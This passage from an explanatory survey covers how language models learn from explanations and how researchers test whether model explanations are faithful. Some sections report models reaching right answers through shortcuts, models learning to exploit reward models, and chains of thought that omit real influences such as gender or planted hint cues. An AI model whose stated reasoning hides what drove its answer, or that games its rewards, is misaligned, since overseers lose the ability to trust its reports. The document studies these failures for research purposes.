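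*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from different sources in such prompts. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B, all from 2024. Besides ECQA and e-SNLI, the tasks were picking the sarcastic sentence from a pair (SNARKS), evaluating true-or-false expressions (Boolean), judging what caused an event in a short story (causal judgment) and solving school-level maths problems (GSM8K). Each prompt contained six examples that the model had got wrong without help, in the hope that the explanations would correct its mistakes.

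Only ECQA and e-SNLI had human explanations. For the self-explanations, the tested model wrote step-by-step reasons for the correct answer, which worked better on average than having it justify its original wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini wrote the external explanations. Given each question and its correct answer, it produced a concise explanation, which Dhaini and colleagues reused for all four models. The table gives accuracy in percent with randomly chosen examples, averaged over the models and five runs. "Chain of thought" means the model reasoned step by step without examples.

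| Task | Examples without explanations | Chain of thought | Self | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 59.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| SNARKS | 58.7 | 75.2 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean | 67.1 | 80.6 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgment | 61.9 | 64.8 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K | 72.4 | 80.9 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

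Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often help on everything but the maths problems, and that external ones are the most dependable. The averages support this mainly for SNARKS and Boolean, where external explanations added more than 20 points. On ECQA and e-SNLI, the best source of explanations beat plain examples by less than a point. Human explanations lowered accuracy on ECQA, and those from o3-mini lowered it by nearly 12 points on e-SNLI. On the maths problems in GSM8K, no source did as well as chain of thought.

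The large gains also come partly from the model's own reasoning. The prompts asked for an explanation as well as an answer, and on SNARKS and Boolean, chain-of-thought prompting alone beat plain examples by more than 13 points.

### Choosing explanations by faithfulness

A faithful self-explanation might be a better guide for the model than an unfaithful one. Dhaini and colleagues tested this by ranking self-explanations with two automatic measures of faithfulness and putting either the highest or the lowest scorers in the prompt. The first measure averages three checks:

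- whether the model can answer questions about the explanation from the explanation itself
- whether its prediction changes when it rewrites the explanation to support another label
- whether it notices that information is missing once the important words are gone from the input

The second measure is a single check in which the model edits the explanation to support another label, then answers the original question in a new session that includes the edited explanation. If it switches to the new label, the original explanation counts as faithful.

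With either measure, choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about one point on average over choosing at random. Choosing the least faithful lowered it by 3.5 points with the first measure and 4.1 with the second. These averages depend heavily on GSM8K. Without it, the most faithful explanations by the first measure did slightly worse than random ones, and the least faithful by the second measure did almost three points better than random ones. On GSM8K, Llama-70B's accuracy rose from 55% to over 90% with the most faithful explanations by either measure, while Mistral-7B's fell from 49% to 8% with the most faithful by the second measure. Such large changes from swapping six examples may have more to do with how a model reacts to particular prompts than with faithfulness.

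In roughly half of all cases, the two measures also disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a single measure as the truth about faithfulness. That is sound advice, though their cutoff may account for part of the disagreement. They counted only the top quarter of scores on the first measure as faithful, so if the second measure rated three quarters of the explanations faithful, the two would disagree on at least half.

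### Content or format

Explanations in a prompt might help because of their content, or because they show the model a way of answering. To tell these apart, researchers keep the format and change the content. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues did this for 40 tasks in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, writing matched control explanations alongside the real ones. Dhaini and colleagues swapped explanations between examples of the same task in one control, and took them from a different task in another, for instance attaching an e-SNLI explanation to an ECQA question.

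They report the losses relative to prompts with matching explanations, chosen by the first faithfulness measure. Swapping cost 3.8 points on average for self-explanations, 5.2 for human ones, 10.2 for those from GPT-4o-mini and 6.4 for those from o3-mini. This shows that content matters, but not whether a mismatched explanation is better than none. Subtracting the losses from the scores they give for the best source on each task allows a rough comparison:

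| Task (source of explanations) | No explanations | Matching | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (human) | 79.1 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| e-SNLI (human) | 72.4 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| SNARKS (o3-mini) | 58.7 | 81.6 | 75.5 |
| Boolean (GPT-4o-mini) | 67.1 | 92.6 | 74.5 |
| Causal judgment (o3-mini) | 61.9 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| GSM8K (self) | 72.4 | 76.3 | 74.1 |

The prompts without explanations used randomly chosen examples, so differences of a point or two mean little. On SNARKS, about three quarters of the gain remained after the swap, and the result was almost identical to that of chain of thought without any examples, so most of the benefit there seems to come from having the model reason before it answers. On Boolean, most of the gain disappeared, and the swapped prompts did worse than chain of thought. A swapped explanation on that task works through a different expression, so it is wrong for the example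 it accompanies. On e-SNLI and causal judgment, the models did worse with swapped explanations than with none, so they evidently used the content of the explanations.

Explanations from another task lowered scores by 7.5 points on average. Dhaini and colleagues stress that they lowered scores on every task, while swapping explanations within a task had mixed effects. But the average loss was between the losses from swapping GPT-4o-mini's and o3-mini's explanations within a task, so explanations from the wrong task were not clearly worse than explanations for the wrong example. SNARKS was an exception, with a loss of 10.1 points compared with 3.3 and 6.1 for the within-task swaps. An explanation swapped within SNARKS still shows how to look for sarcasm, unlike one from another task.

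### Learning from written rules

Reasons can also take the form of rules that cover many cases. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training models on the text of the company's safety rules. Older methods used such rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer them from many examples. OpenAI argues that this wastes data and leaves the model unsure about borderline cases.

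The method starts with a model that can reason at length but has had no safety training. For each prompt $x$, the developers put the relevant rules $s$ in front of the model, which writes a chain of thought $z$ that refers to them and then an answer $y$. A second model that also has access to the rules filters out poor results. The developers then delete the rules from the prompt and fine-tune on what remains:

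$$(z, y) \sim p(z, y \mid x, s), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(z, y \mid x).$$

The model has to store the rules in its parameters to reproduce this reasoning without seeing $s$. Reinforcement learning follows, with the second model scoring the answers. People write the rules, but they don't have to write or label individual explanations. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter code how to take payments for a website that the police can't trace. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the request, compares it with the policy on helping people break the law, and decides to refuse.

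OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules, because o1 also learned through reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, according to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), and that alone could make it harder to trick.

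Later work has tried the idea on other models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SafeChain and STAR-1, two training sets that pair harmful requests with detailed reasoning and a clear refusal. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and reduced reasoning ability by about 1.1%. The survey also mentions a study in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety, so detailed reasoning may matter less than expected.

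The quality of the reasons also depends on the model that writes them. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), weaker models learned from the reasoning of stronger ones, and larger teacher models gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts. The study attributes unsafe behaviour in the trained models to the base models they started from.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compared long, detailed safety codes with short codes plus example cases, using open-source models that reason less well than OpenAI's. Referring to the detailed codes consistently made the models less helpful but only sometimes made them safer. Training on short codes with cases made the models safer, and their behaviour carried over better to new situations. Similarly, RoBERTa could use an explanation in the counting task only if the training examples showed what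 the explanation meant.

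## Replacing human explanations with machine-written ones

Good human explanations take a lot of labour to collect. A language model can write as many as needed, and Dhaini and colleagues found that these can do about as well as human ones in few-shot prompts. Choosing which ones to train on is harder than generating them.

### Writing several and keeping the best

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, crowd workers rate explanations instead of writing them. The researchers wrote 115 explanations themselves and put 8 to 24 of them in each prompt. GPT-3 then generated five explanations for each question, given the correct answer, and three crowd workers marked each explanation as acceptable or not. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, T0-3B, to predict these ratings and used it as a filter that selects one of GPT-3's five explanations for a new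 question.

The table shows how often all three raters accepted the chosen explanation, in percent.

| How the explanation is chosen | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6 | 14.7 |
| By a filter that sees only the explanations | 47.3 | 30.9 |
| By GPT-3's own probabilities | 52.0 | 32.0 |
| By the full filter | 59.9 | 38.7 |
| By a perfect judge | 82.0 | 52.4 |

The filter closed a quarter to a third of the gap between GPT-3's own ranking and a perfect choice. A filter that wasn't given the question still did much better than chance, so raters' preferences probably depend partly on style. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the filtered explanations to ECQA's human-written ones by 70% to 20%, but slightly preferred e-SNLI's human-written explanations to the filtered ones.

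People still had to supply the examples, the correct answers and the ratings. About 5,000 ratings per task were enough for a version that did nearly as well. These ratings measure plausibility, and GPT-3 could justify the correct answer equally well even when it would have chosen a different one. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but developers still use rejection sampling, in which they generate many outputs and train on the best.

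### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. For *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) wrote or borrowed about ten worked examples per task. They used these to prompt PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to explain and label every training input. They then trained T5 models with the two-part loss from the previous section, using PaLM's explanations instead of human ones.

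A prefix on the input determines whether T5 writes the label or the explanation. After training, T5 can write the label without the explanation, and PaLM is no longer needed.

The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a T5 model with 220 million parameters. People provided the labels. ANLI is a harder dataset for natural language inference, and SVAMP consists of maths word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
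|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| PaLM's explanation and the label as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Separate outputs, explanations from a 20-billion-parameter model | 89.1 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
| Separate outputs, explanations from PaLM | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Earlier studies had found no benefit from training models to produce free-text explanations. Keeping the answer and the explanation as separate outputs seems to matter, because accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell when T5 wrote both as one text, much as Yao and colleagues found with human explanations. Training with machine-written explanations raised accuracy by only about a point on e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA, but using them with an eighth of e-SNLI beat training on the full dataset without them.

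This procedure includes no check on the explanations. When people provide the labels, PaLM's explanation may even support a different label from the one T5 is trained to predict. Newer models have long outperformed both T5 and PaLM, but distillation is still used, now with much longer chains of thought from models such as DeepSeek-R1.

### Bootstrapping from right answers

A model can also learn from its own explanations, given some way to select the good ones. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, select them by their answers:

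1. The model writes an explanation and then an answer for each training question, following a few worked examples.
2. If the answer is right, the explanation goes into the training set.
3. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt. An explanation that now reaches this answer also goes into the training set, without the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and repeat the process with the result.

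Leaving out the retries, this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters, is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(z,y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)} \left[ \mathbb{1}(y = y_i)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z, y \mid x_i) \right],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer. A failed attempt contributes nothing, so without retries the model would learn nothing from questions it never gets right.

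Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers without explanations. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without retries and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. On the maths problems in GSM8K, GPT-J scored only 10.7% with STaR, up from 5.8% with fine-tuning on answers. For CommonsenseQA, people had to supply ten explanations and 9,741 questions with answers.

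By January 2026, newer methods were using STaR as a baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026), for example, notes that STaR often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Large-scale reinforcement learning has largely replaced STaR.

### Reinforcement learning from checked answers

*What Broke & Why* (2026) sums up this approach as "check the destination, skip the path". The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the best-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a model called R1-Zero, it sampled 16 outputs for each question. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, or ran code against tests, and gave another reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Each output's total reward $r_i$ then became a score relative to its group:

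$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format and four have the right answer. Counting only the answer reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes the right outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far the model may change at each step. Unlike STaR, this method therefore also learns from wrong outputs.

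R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek supplied no written reasoning at this stage, but the base model had already learned from a lot of mathematics and code, and from some web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI models.

The resulting chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. For tasks such as writing, whose results no program can reliably check, DeepSeek used human-annotated data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Few-shot examples consistently made R1 perform worse, so the benefits of explanations in prompts may not carry over to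 models of this kind.

Reinforcement learning from checked answers has since become standard, but the checks can still go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a check may reject a correct answer because of how the model formats it, so developers often combine exact matching with software that recognises equivalent formulas.

### Labels on individual steps

A single reward for a long chain of thought does not show which steps were good. Process reward models score each step separately. According to Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, such models learn either from people's labels or from labels estimated with rollouts. In a rollout, a model completes the solution from a given step onwards. If it does so $K$ times, step $t$ can get the score

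$$q_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(y_k = y),$$

the share of completions that reach the correct answer $y$. Nobody has to read the step, but the score only indirectly reflects whether it is right. If six of eight completions notice a mistake and correct it, the mistaken step gets 0.75. A correct step just before a difficult part of the problem might get 0.25.

Gull and colleagues describe rollout labels as noisy and add that process reward models, which mostly learn from mathematics, generalise poorly to other fields. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained R1-Zero because it had seen models learn to exploit them.

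DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning itself in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a paper on mathematical proofs. One model learns to find errors in proofs, and a further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the reported errors are real. The model that writes the proofs learns to find and fix problems in its work before submitting it. As the proofs get harder, DeepSeek uses more computation to check them and turns the results into new training labels, which replace human annotation at that stage.

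### How a wrong explanation gets through

Suppose a model is asked whether a man playing guitar on stage is asleep, and it writes "Guitarists never sleep, so the answer is no." The answer is right, but the explanation is false. STaR would still keep the explanation, and reinforcement learning would reward it.

We can estimate how often this happens. Let $a$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and assume these always reach the right answer. Let $g$ be the chance that an unsound attempt reaches it anyway. Then the share of kept explanations that are unsound is

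$$w = \frac{(1-a)\,g}{a + (1-a)\,g}.$$

| Sound attempts | Two options ($g = 1/2$) | Five options ($g = 1/5$) | Open answer ($g = 1/100$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 67% | 44% | 4% |

Checking whether an explanation leads to the right answer filters explanations fairly well when the answer is hard to guess, but badly when there are two options and the model is weak. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions yield many poor explanations, and call filtering them an open problem.

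Retrying failed attempts with the answer shown can make this worse. In the two-option case with 60% sound attempts, 20% of attempts fail. If every retry reaches the given answer with an unsound explanation, the unsound share rises from 25% to 40%, the same as with no filter. In one of STaR's examples, Billy has bought coffee and is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model writes that people wait for flights at an airport, but then concludes, "Therefore, the answer is train station", which is the official answer.

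Sampling more randomly does not solve the problem either. When Zelikman and colleagues tried it in place of retries, the model more often reached right answers through wrong reasoning, and its written steps in arithmetic became meaningless.

Reinforcement learning does better, because an unsound method also loses reward when it gives a wrong answer. In the same two-option case, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A sound attempt scores 0.5, while an unsound one scores 0.5 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of −0.75. Training will therefore tend to eliminate guessing as long as the model sometimes reasons soundly. But if an unsound method always gives the right answer on the training questions, it gets the same reward as a sound one. A shortcut like relying on the word "asleep" comes close to doing this.

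### How common this is

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a study by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time for o1, 14.3% for o3-mini and never for DeepSeek R1. These models are now old, and Olympiad problems are meant to need a proof.

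Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tested newer models on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models judged whether each solution derived its answer or used a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying out numbers. The panel found shortcuts in 8.2% of right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% from GPT-5.5 and 44.1% from the much weaker GPT-4.1. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

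Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts found but wrongly flagged only 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. At those error rates, however, the panel would undercount shortcuts only if they made up more than about 30% of all solutions, so the figures for the best models could be too high.

A shortcut can also be a valid reason. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But the multiplication proves the answer, so it is a good explanation of why the answer is right.

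Their other experiment is more convincing. They told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them give up if they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of problems with both a right answer and a proper derivation fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

Gull and colleagues measured a narrower kind of error. They generated engineering problems from templates that also compute every intermediate quantity, then used a program to recheck the arithmetic in each response. The program flagged a calculation in 0.6% of correct answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 14.3% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 23.2% from Qwen3-235B. An expert confirmed 171 of the 189 flags that could be decided. The ranking partly reflects how much work each model shows, since Qwen3-235B's responses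 contained about three times as many checkable calculations as DeepSeek's.

Answer checks also discard good reasoning. In the four models with the lowest accuracy, responses with wrong answers still contained about half of the correct intermediate quantities. Experts traced most wrong answers to calculation errors.

### What a machine can check

A formal proof can't succeed by luck, because in a language such as Lean, a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Someone or something must first translate the problem into Lean without changing its meaning. Zelikman and colleagues noted that many domains don't meet the conditions for such methods. For example, no accepted formal system can prove that a dog is likely to bark up a tree.

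*VeriLogic* (2026) combines formal checks with ordinary text. For logic problems in which a statement is true, false or unknown, it gives separate rewards for the right verdict, a valid proof and agreement between the two. If the model correctly concludes that a statement is true but its proof fails, it gets 1 for the verdict and 0 for both the proof and the agreement, so a lucky guess earns less than a proper solution. However, "unknown" verdicts earn no proof reward, and the system does not check every sentence of the reasoning, so a false sentence can accompany a valid proof.

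Running code is a less strict check. Passing tests shows that a program gives the right outputs on those tests, so this too checks the answer. Recalculating arithmetic checks individual steps, but not whether the model used the right formula. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers, and their automatic checks caught none. Four language models acting as judges caught at most about a third.

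Even a valid proof shows only that the conclusion follows, and the model may have reached its answer another way. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks, rewarding it for right answers. They cut its reasoning short at different points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. They also tested whether another model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

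Accuracy improved, but the answer came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient on its own in 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, so the model probably never needed the reasoning for those tasks.

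Yu and colleagues found two remedies. Fine-tuning on a small set of good reasoning examples before reinforcement learning raised both measures, but someone has to supply the examples. Adding the two measures to the reward also worked, without lowering accuracy or requiring people to write out reasoning.

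## Testing faithfulness by changing the input or the explanation

When Yu and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, they could see whether its answer depended on the missing part. Experiments like this can test faithfulness because their results depend on the model, whereas BLEU or a human rating depends only on the text. In each test below, researchers change the input, the explanation or the model and check whether the effect on the answer is what the explanation would lead one to expect. The tests can catch particular failures, but passing them does not prove an explanation is faithful.

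### Searching for contradictions

A model might justify one answer with "there is a dog in the image" and another answer about the same image with "there is no dog in the image". In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for such contradictions in the best e-SNLI model of the time, which writes an explanation and then predicts the label from the explanation alone.

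For each test item, the researchers first created contradictory versions of the model's explanation. They deleted a "not" or moved the content into the template of another label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep." A second network, trained to run the explainer backwards, took the premise and a contradictory explanation and wrote a hypothesis that might produce that explanation. The researchers then gave the new hypothesis to the original model, and the search succeeded if the model wrote one of the contradictory explanations word for word.

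One premise describes a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it generated "Snowboarding is not done outside."

Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which leaves about 443 pairs, or 4.5% of the test set. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had found none.

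A contradiction between two explanations doesn't prove that either is unfaithful. The model may have detected the dog when answering one question and missed it when answering the other, in which case both explanations are faithful and one of the decisions is bad. This is a serious possibility for the e-SNLI model because its labels came from its explanations, so "Snowboarding is not done outside" may well be why it predicted the label "contradiction". Consistency doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a model can give the same unfaithful explanation every time.

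### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, looked for words that change a model's answer when someone inserts them into the input. Let $W$ be the inserted words, $y$ the original answer, and $y'$ and $z'$ the new answer and its explanation. Then

$$y' \neq y \ \text{ and } \ W \cap z' = \varnothing \quad \Rightarrow \quad z' \text{ is unfaithful.}$$

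In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted neutral, with the explanation "not all men are tall". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the prediction to contradiction, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person," did not mention the word "blue".

The researchers tried four insertions at each of four positions, both with random adjectives and adverbs and with text from a T5 model trained to write insertions for a chosen label. They tested four T5 models per dataset, which differed in how they combined answering and explaining. An insertion that the explanation didn't mention changed the answer for 31–37% of the items in e-SNLI, 49–59% in CoS-E and 43–52% in ComVE. No way of combining the two tasks consistently produced more faithful explanations than the others.

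These figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. The test allowed up to 32 attempts per item, and one failure was enough to count, so a longer search would probably raise the percentages. The insertion may also have shifted the model's focus to another part of the input, which the explanation then correctly mentioned. Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare.

Their other test builds a new input from the explanation. If the stated reasons were enough for the original answer, they should produce the same answer on their own. One model labeled a pair about people talking outside a building as neutral and generated the explanation, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis, and the model labeled the new pair as entailment, contradicting its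 own explanation.

The test works only on explanations that fit a template, so the researchers could apply it to just 39–45% of the e-SNLI items. The label changed for about a fifth of these. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, and the model's choice changed in 23–40% of cases. Some of the failures may come from explanations that were incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the new input leaves out everything the explanation did not mention.

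### Mentions that carry no information

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out two problems with the insertion test. A model can get a perfect score by copying the whole input into its explanation. Also, an insertion that raises the probability of a label from 49% to 51% can count as a change of answer, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

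They therefore measured how far each insertion moved the model's probabilities, from $P$ to $P'$:

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |P'(y) - P(y)|.$$

Their score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Mentioning every word, or words at random, does not raise the score. In one example, the hypothesis is that the horses pulling a carriage are scrawny. When the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses" in the premise, Llama 2 70B's probabilities moved by 0.7, and the model explained that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny". This is a bad reason, but the explanation does mention the word that changed the answer.

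The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards.

| Dataset | Answer-changing insertions not mentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations look the most faithful by the first measure and the least faithful by the second. The model was imitating ECQA's long human explanations, which repeat much of the question, so it mentioned most inserted words whether they mattered or not.

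Correlation has a weakness too, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. When few insertions change the model's answer, the score depends mostly on how often the explanation mentions insertions that leave the answer unchanged. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer, and telling the model to be concise raised its score.

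They proposed treating the explanation as a classifier that picks out the words that matter. Its true positive rate is the share of answer-changing insertions that it mentions, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless insertions that it mentions. They ran each model with five instructions about length and combined the two rates into one score, which is 0.5 for uninformative explanations and 1 for perfect ones. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. The researchers caution that these were common-sense tasks, where people would probably approve of a good model's real reasons. A model might be less faithful about reasons that people would object to.

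### From odd words to whole concepts

Random insertions often produce strange text. In another example with Qwen 2.5 72B, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The model gave neutral a probability of 99.8%. When the building was described as "greyish", the model gave entailment a probability of 93.8%, and its explanation did not mention the colour. It is hard to say what a good explanation would have been.

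Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that such inputs are often irrelevant or unlike real data. Siegel and colleagues had tried to address this by having a language model rate the altered sentences for naturalness. They kept the top 20% in 2024, but many of these were still odd, so they kept only the top 5% in 2025.

This objection limits how far the results generalise, but it doesn't make them wrong, because the greyish building did change the answer and the explanation left it out. If faithfulness can vary between regions of the input space, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose, we may learn little about ordinary sentences from a failure on odd ones. Mayne and colleagues instead compare real records, such as two patients who differ in one or two features. These are more natural, but when two features differ, we can't tell from the comparison which one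 changed the answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change one concept at a time. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

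To measure this systematically, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one of them removed or swapped. The effect of a concept $C$ with value $c$ is the average change in the model's answers when $c$ becomes some other value $c'$:

$$\text{CE}(C) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of alternative values and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. They also computed how often the explanations implied that the concept had influenced the answer. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts. The model answered each version 50 times, and a statistical model pooled the estimates across questions.

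On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The margins of error are about ±0.3, so the ranking is uncertain.

The individual cases are more informative than the scores because they show which influence an explanation left out. One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mentions of wealth, it often picked the man asking for help. The story was no less ambiguous, so the mentions of wealth must have contributed to the original refusal. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training caused this.

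In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but the explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect.

Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. Mayne and colleagues report that when they applied it to breast cancer data, it produced medically inconsistent patient records.

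### Planting a cue

Researchers can also add a cue to the prompt that is likely to sway the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who found that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length. When a cue influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

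Researchers usually run each question twice, first without a cue and then with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they count the cue as having influenced it. The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and the cue changes 200 of the answers. In 50 of these cases, the chain of thought gives the cue as a reason, so the disclosure rate is 50/200, or 25%. The rate excludes the other 800 questions, where the cue did not change the answer but the model may still have cited it. The table compares three imaginary models.

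| Model | Cites the cue when it changed the answer (200 cases) | Cites the cue when it did not (800 cases) | Citations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (25%) | 8 (1%) | 86% |
| B | 50 (25%) | 200 (25%) | 20% |
| C | 200 (100%) | 800 (100%) | 20% |

A and B have the same disclosure rate. A reader can be fairly sure that the cue mattered when A cites it, but learns nothing when B does, because the chance that it mattered is still 20%, the same as across all cases. C discloses every real influence but is as uninformative as B. We therefore need both the rate of missed influences, which is 75% for A and B, and the rate of false mentions. False mentions are harder to measure, because a cue can make a model more confident without changing its answer, and citing it would then be accurate.

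Young's study covers only the 200-case side of this comparison. It tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from 2025 and early 2026 on 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size.

Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other language models. The two methods often disagreed, as these disclosure rates show:

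| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer a grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
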